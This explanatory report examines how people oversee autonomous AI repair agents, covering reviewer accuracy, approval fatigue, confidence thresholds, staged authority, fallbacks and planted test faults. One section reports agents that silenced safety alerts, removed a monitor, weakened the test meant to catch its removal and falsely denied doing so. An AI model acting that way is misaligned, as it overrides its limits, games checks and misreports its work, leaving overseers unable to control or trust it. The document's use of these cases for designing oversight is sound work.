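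Explanations don't reliably help people reject bad advice, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with AI than without it when the AI was wrong. People defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is worrying for repairs because the faults that most need a second opinion are often the hardest to verify.

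### Reviewing an agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch a coding agent's mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six participants each did two rounds of three Python tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that failed the provided checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

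Reviewers corrected 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they corrected it, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would reveal very little.

The time participants spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A company could treat very quick approvals as unreviewed, although some people would learn to wait before approving. Knowing Python also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

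A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people relax again after a single success.

Better displays have had limited success. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. However, according to slides from NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but transparency can reduce those problems.

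### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Many agents ask a person to approve each risky action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The study covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

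Repeated approval is also poor evidence that users trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may approve requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A company that expands an agent's authority because people have approved its last thousand requests may be relying on approvals given for these reasons.

Automatic approval isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users did. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of approving each command. This is reasonable if the agent's actions are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent won't reverse something like a payment it has already made.

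### When should a repairer act alone?

Suppose a diagnosis is right with probability p. Acting on it gains a benefit B if it is right and does harm H if it is wrong, while escalating the case to a person counts as zero. On average, acting gains pB − (1 − p)H. The repairer should therefore act alone only if

p > H / (B + H)

If B is 10 and H is 50, the threshold is 50/60, or about 0.83. The repairer should escalate a diagnosis with a 0.5 chance of being right and act on one with a 0.9 chance.

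| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Average result of acting |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 |
| 0.7 | −8 |
| 0.83 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | +4 |

The rule is only as reliable as the probability the repairer reports. If it reports a 90% chance of being right but is right only 70% of the time, it will act on a calculated average gain of 4 when the actual result is an average loss of 8.

Counting escalation as zero ignores any harm done by waiting for a person. If that harm is 20, say because suppliers go unpaid, acting becomes worthwhile at a lower probability, (50 − 20)/60 = 0.5, even though the repairer is no more accurate.

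Escalation also depends on the reviewer noticing wrong diagnoses. Suppose the repairer is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer approves every correct diagnosis and rejects a share c of the wrong ones. If a rejected repair counts as zero, the average result is 7 − 15(1 − c), so the reviewer has to catch more than 53% of the wrong diagnoses to avoid a loss. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study corrected 39% of the silent defects across both rounds. A reviewer who caught wrong diagnoses at that rate would lose about 2 per case. Reviewing repairs differs from reviewing Python, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers do better without measuring their performance.

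### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, about 90 of every 100 diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence should be right.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, using the probability it assigned to each answer as its confidence. After initial training, the two differed by less than 1 percentage point on average. After further training to make the model a useful assistant, the gap was about 7 points. Asking a model to state its confidence in words can give worse results. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were generally overconfident.

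Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But good calibration on exam questions would not show that a model is well calibrated on faults, where the evidence may be missing. Some of Zhu and Pu's models named a single origin even when the evidence was missing.

A company should therefore measure calibration on its own faults by recording each stated confidence and whether the repair worked. This takes more cases than people tend to expect. A repairer that is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of getting at least 17 of its first 20 diagnoses right, which would make it appear to exceed the threshold of 0.83. If enough cases show that repairs stated at 90% confidence work only 70% of the time, the company can replace the stated figure with the measured one before applying the rule.

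*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents at Microsoft that repair a cloud provider's network. The agents estimate their confidence in each diagnosis and escalate when that confidence is too low, but Malik doesn't report how accurate the estimates are.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work weakened the systems that monitored them. The first happened on 3 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A researcher had told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages in the company's Slack, and the agent took this as a reason to turn off safety alerts as well.

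Help Net Security reports that the agent had at first decided the instruction did not cover safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and silenced the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no alert reached a person. The agent told the researcher, truthfully, that it had sent no messages, but did not mention that it had silenced the safety alerts.

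Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying part of another project, even though another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. It passed the work to a subordinate agent with a looser version of that requirement, and both treated the looser version as permission to remove the monitor. They also changed the test that should have detected the monitor's absence. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said it had not.

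OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. To find out, it plans to compare matched tasks, rerun the agents from the same points and examine their internal activity.

An agent that maintains the oversight system can change the evidence people use to judge the agent. If it turns off alerts, its record looks better, and a company that grants authority based on that record may give it more. The agent can still find bugs in a monitor and draft changes, but something it can't edit should determine whether the monitor is running.

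OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It updated the automatic reviewer it requires for internal coding agents to look for and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. The shutdown seems a stronger measure than the reviewer, because it would apply regardless of why the monitor was missing. Regular test alerts would also help. If a person expects one every hour, a missed alert would warn them that the monitoring may have failed.

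The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from its public dataset. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

### Reversible actions and approval gates

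A wrong repair does less harm if the repairer starts with actions that are easy to undo. If a quick rollback reduces H from 50 to 5, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.33, so a repairer that is right 70% of the time can act alone.

A rollback helps only if somebody or something notices that the repair was wrong. Suppose 80% of wrong repairs are noticed and the other 20% still do harm of 50. The average harm is then 14, and the threshold rises to 0.58. That is still a large improvement, but designers who assume every wrong repair will be rolled back will set the threshold too low.

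An approval gate can use reversibility to decide which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. This should reduce reviewer fatigue, but it moves some of the risk to the classifier, which might let a dangerous action through as routine. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action is recoverable, so that people can judge it by its consequences instead of its type.

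Trying the repair on a copy first is better still. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight commercial products that monitor or repair the software that moves and processes data. One supplier, Databricks, offers a preview of an agent that tests its fixes on cloned data and applies them once a user approves. It can do this because Databricks already controls the data, the schedule and the map of dependencies. The most autonomous products work best when a customer's whole system is on one supplier's platform. An agent has less information when it repairs a mixture of systems, so its competence on one platform may not carry over.

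Eshun and colleagues also propose their own design, which sends known failures to fixed rules and uses language models only for incidents that need more interpretation. A policy gate determines whether a person must confirm each repair. Using fixed rules for known failures is sensible because engineers can test each rule thoroughly on the faults it covers. However, the paper reports no measurements, so it is not evidence that the design works.

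### Authority that grows with a record

Malik's network agents gain authority in stages. At level 0, an agent only gives advice. At level 1 it acts after a person approves, at level 2 it acts first and a person reviews the action later, and at level 3 it handles approved categories of incident alone. At level 4 it can also refine its own procedures. To be promoted, an agent must spend a minimum period meeting targets for its success rate, its speed, and how often people override it or the system rolls back its work. If it fails too often in one category, it automatically loses authority for that category.

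Separate records for each category are important because an overall success rate can hide incompetence at rare faults. Suppose a repairer handles 900 familiar incidents with 98% success and 100 unfamiliar ones with 40% success. Its overall success rate is 92%, well above the threshold of 83%. With the same benefit and harm as before, the repairer gains an average of 8.8 on each familiar incident but loses an average of 26 on each unfamiliar one. Escalating the unfamiliar incidents would raise the total gain from 5,320 to 7,920.

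Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. Malik usefully specifies which faults the success rate covers, but doesn't say how many incidents there were or how often the agents repaired a real fault wrongly. The account comes from the company that runs the network. The results are promising for familiar network faults but provide little evidence about how the agents handle unfamiliar ones, which Malik acknowledges still need people.

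A repairer takes a long time to build a track record on rare faults. It needs 17 correct repairs in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that its success rate is above 0.83 (0.83^17 is less than 5%). If the fault appears once a month, that takes 17 months. For a more dangerous repair with a threshold of 0.99, it takes 299 months, or almost 25 years.

By then, the company will probably have replaced the model. OpenAI warns that the evidence that gave it confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A cautious company would therefore move a new model down a level or two until the tests have been repeated, even if the model is better on average.

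### A simple fallback

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), limits the harm a complex program can do without requiring proof that the program is correct. A complex controller runs the system because it performs better, and a simpler, verified controller is the backup. A third component monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

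For example, a program can sort a list with a fast, complicated method and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, the program uses a slow method that engineers have verified. The list always ends up sorted, and usually quickly. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's control laws.

The invoice company could use a fallback program that pays an invoice only if it exactly matches a purchase order and its number has never appeared in the ledger. All other invoices would wait for a person. The company would have to switch to the fallback before money left the account, since the fallback can't recover a payment. The company could also cap how much the agent can pay between checks, so that it can afford the worst case.

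Simplex works only if someone can define the safe states and build a simple controller that keeps the system within them. Engineers can do this for many physical machines and for some narrow software tasks. It is much harder for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list all the harmful states it might cause. Stopping is a good enough fallback in some settings. For example, Control Room denies every request if it goes down. But a hospital or an aircraft usually can't stop everything while people investigate.

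### Checking recovery independently

The program that made a repair shouldn't be the only check on whether it worked. In Malik's design, a separate verification agent runs health checks, compares the network with the result the plan predicted, and watches for the fault to return over a set period. If the checks fail, the system rolls the repair back. Verification works best if the verifier uses a different model and different readings from the planner.

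What the verifier checks matters too. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, gives human reviewers six questions about each recovery, including whether the wrong values are correct again, whether the agent told the user about the error before fixing it, and whether the user agreed to the fix. Reviewers also check the agent's statements against its tool results and look for other changes the user had not agreed to.

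A standard health check would cover only the first of these questions. For example, if the invoice agent corrected a double payment by cancelling the supplier's next invoice, the totals would balance, but the supplier would be owed money and nobody would have agreed to the change. Asking the questions about honesty would also have exposed the agent that denied removing its monitor, if the reviewer could see the records of its actions.

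### Planting faults on purpose

Engineers can test both the repairer and the people who supervise it by deliberately causing rare faults in a copy of the system. They can then see whether the repairer diagnoses the faults, which is much quicker than waiting 17 months. However, planted faults may be easier to diagnose than natural ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known bad outputs among the requests that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and keeping some decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. If a reviewer handles 200 requests a week and 2% are planted, there will be 40 test cases after ten weeks. If the reviewer catches 30 of them, the true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 90%. This estimate is imprecise, but much more informative than the reviewer's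 own confidence.

Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often in order to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Planted requests partly avoid this problem if the company reveals them afterwards and keeps them out of the agent's record. They must also be impossible to carry out, in case the reviewer approves them.

### Faster automation or human approval?

The main argument for letting a repairer act alone is that people are too slow. Malik points out that network failures can spread within seconds, while a human investigation takes minutes to hours. Bainbridge accepted this argument for very fast failures, which she thought need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People can also be slow when they have plenty of information. In September,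 OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop a training run that its monitor had flagged.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because agents can take wrong actions with harmful or irreversible consequences. Developers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and people who review only the output will miss some errors.

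Each argument is right about a different action. Freezing the invoice agent's credentials does limited harm even if the alarm is false, and each minute of delay could lose more money, so the loop should do it automatically. Rewriting the supplier list could do lasting damage, and with the agent frozen, a person has time to check. The decision is harder when a wrong repair is irreversible and waiting is also very harmful. In those cases, a hurried reviewer's approval provides little protection, and Bainbridge's advice not to build the system deserves more attention than it usually gets.

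Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but not human approval of each action. An AI system that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure can count as high-risk, while an ordinary invoice agent probably wouldn't. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

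The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented the bias. A stop button doesn't help much either if the overseer is confident that nothing is wrong. A provider that has measured how many planted errors its overseers catch would have much stronger evidence that its oversight works.
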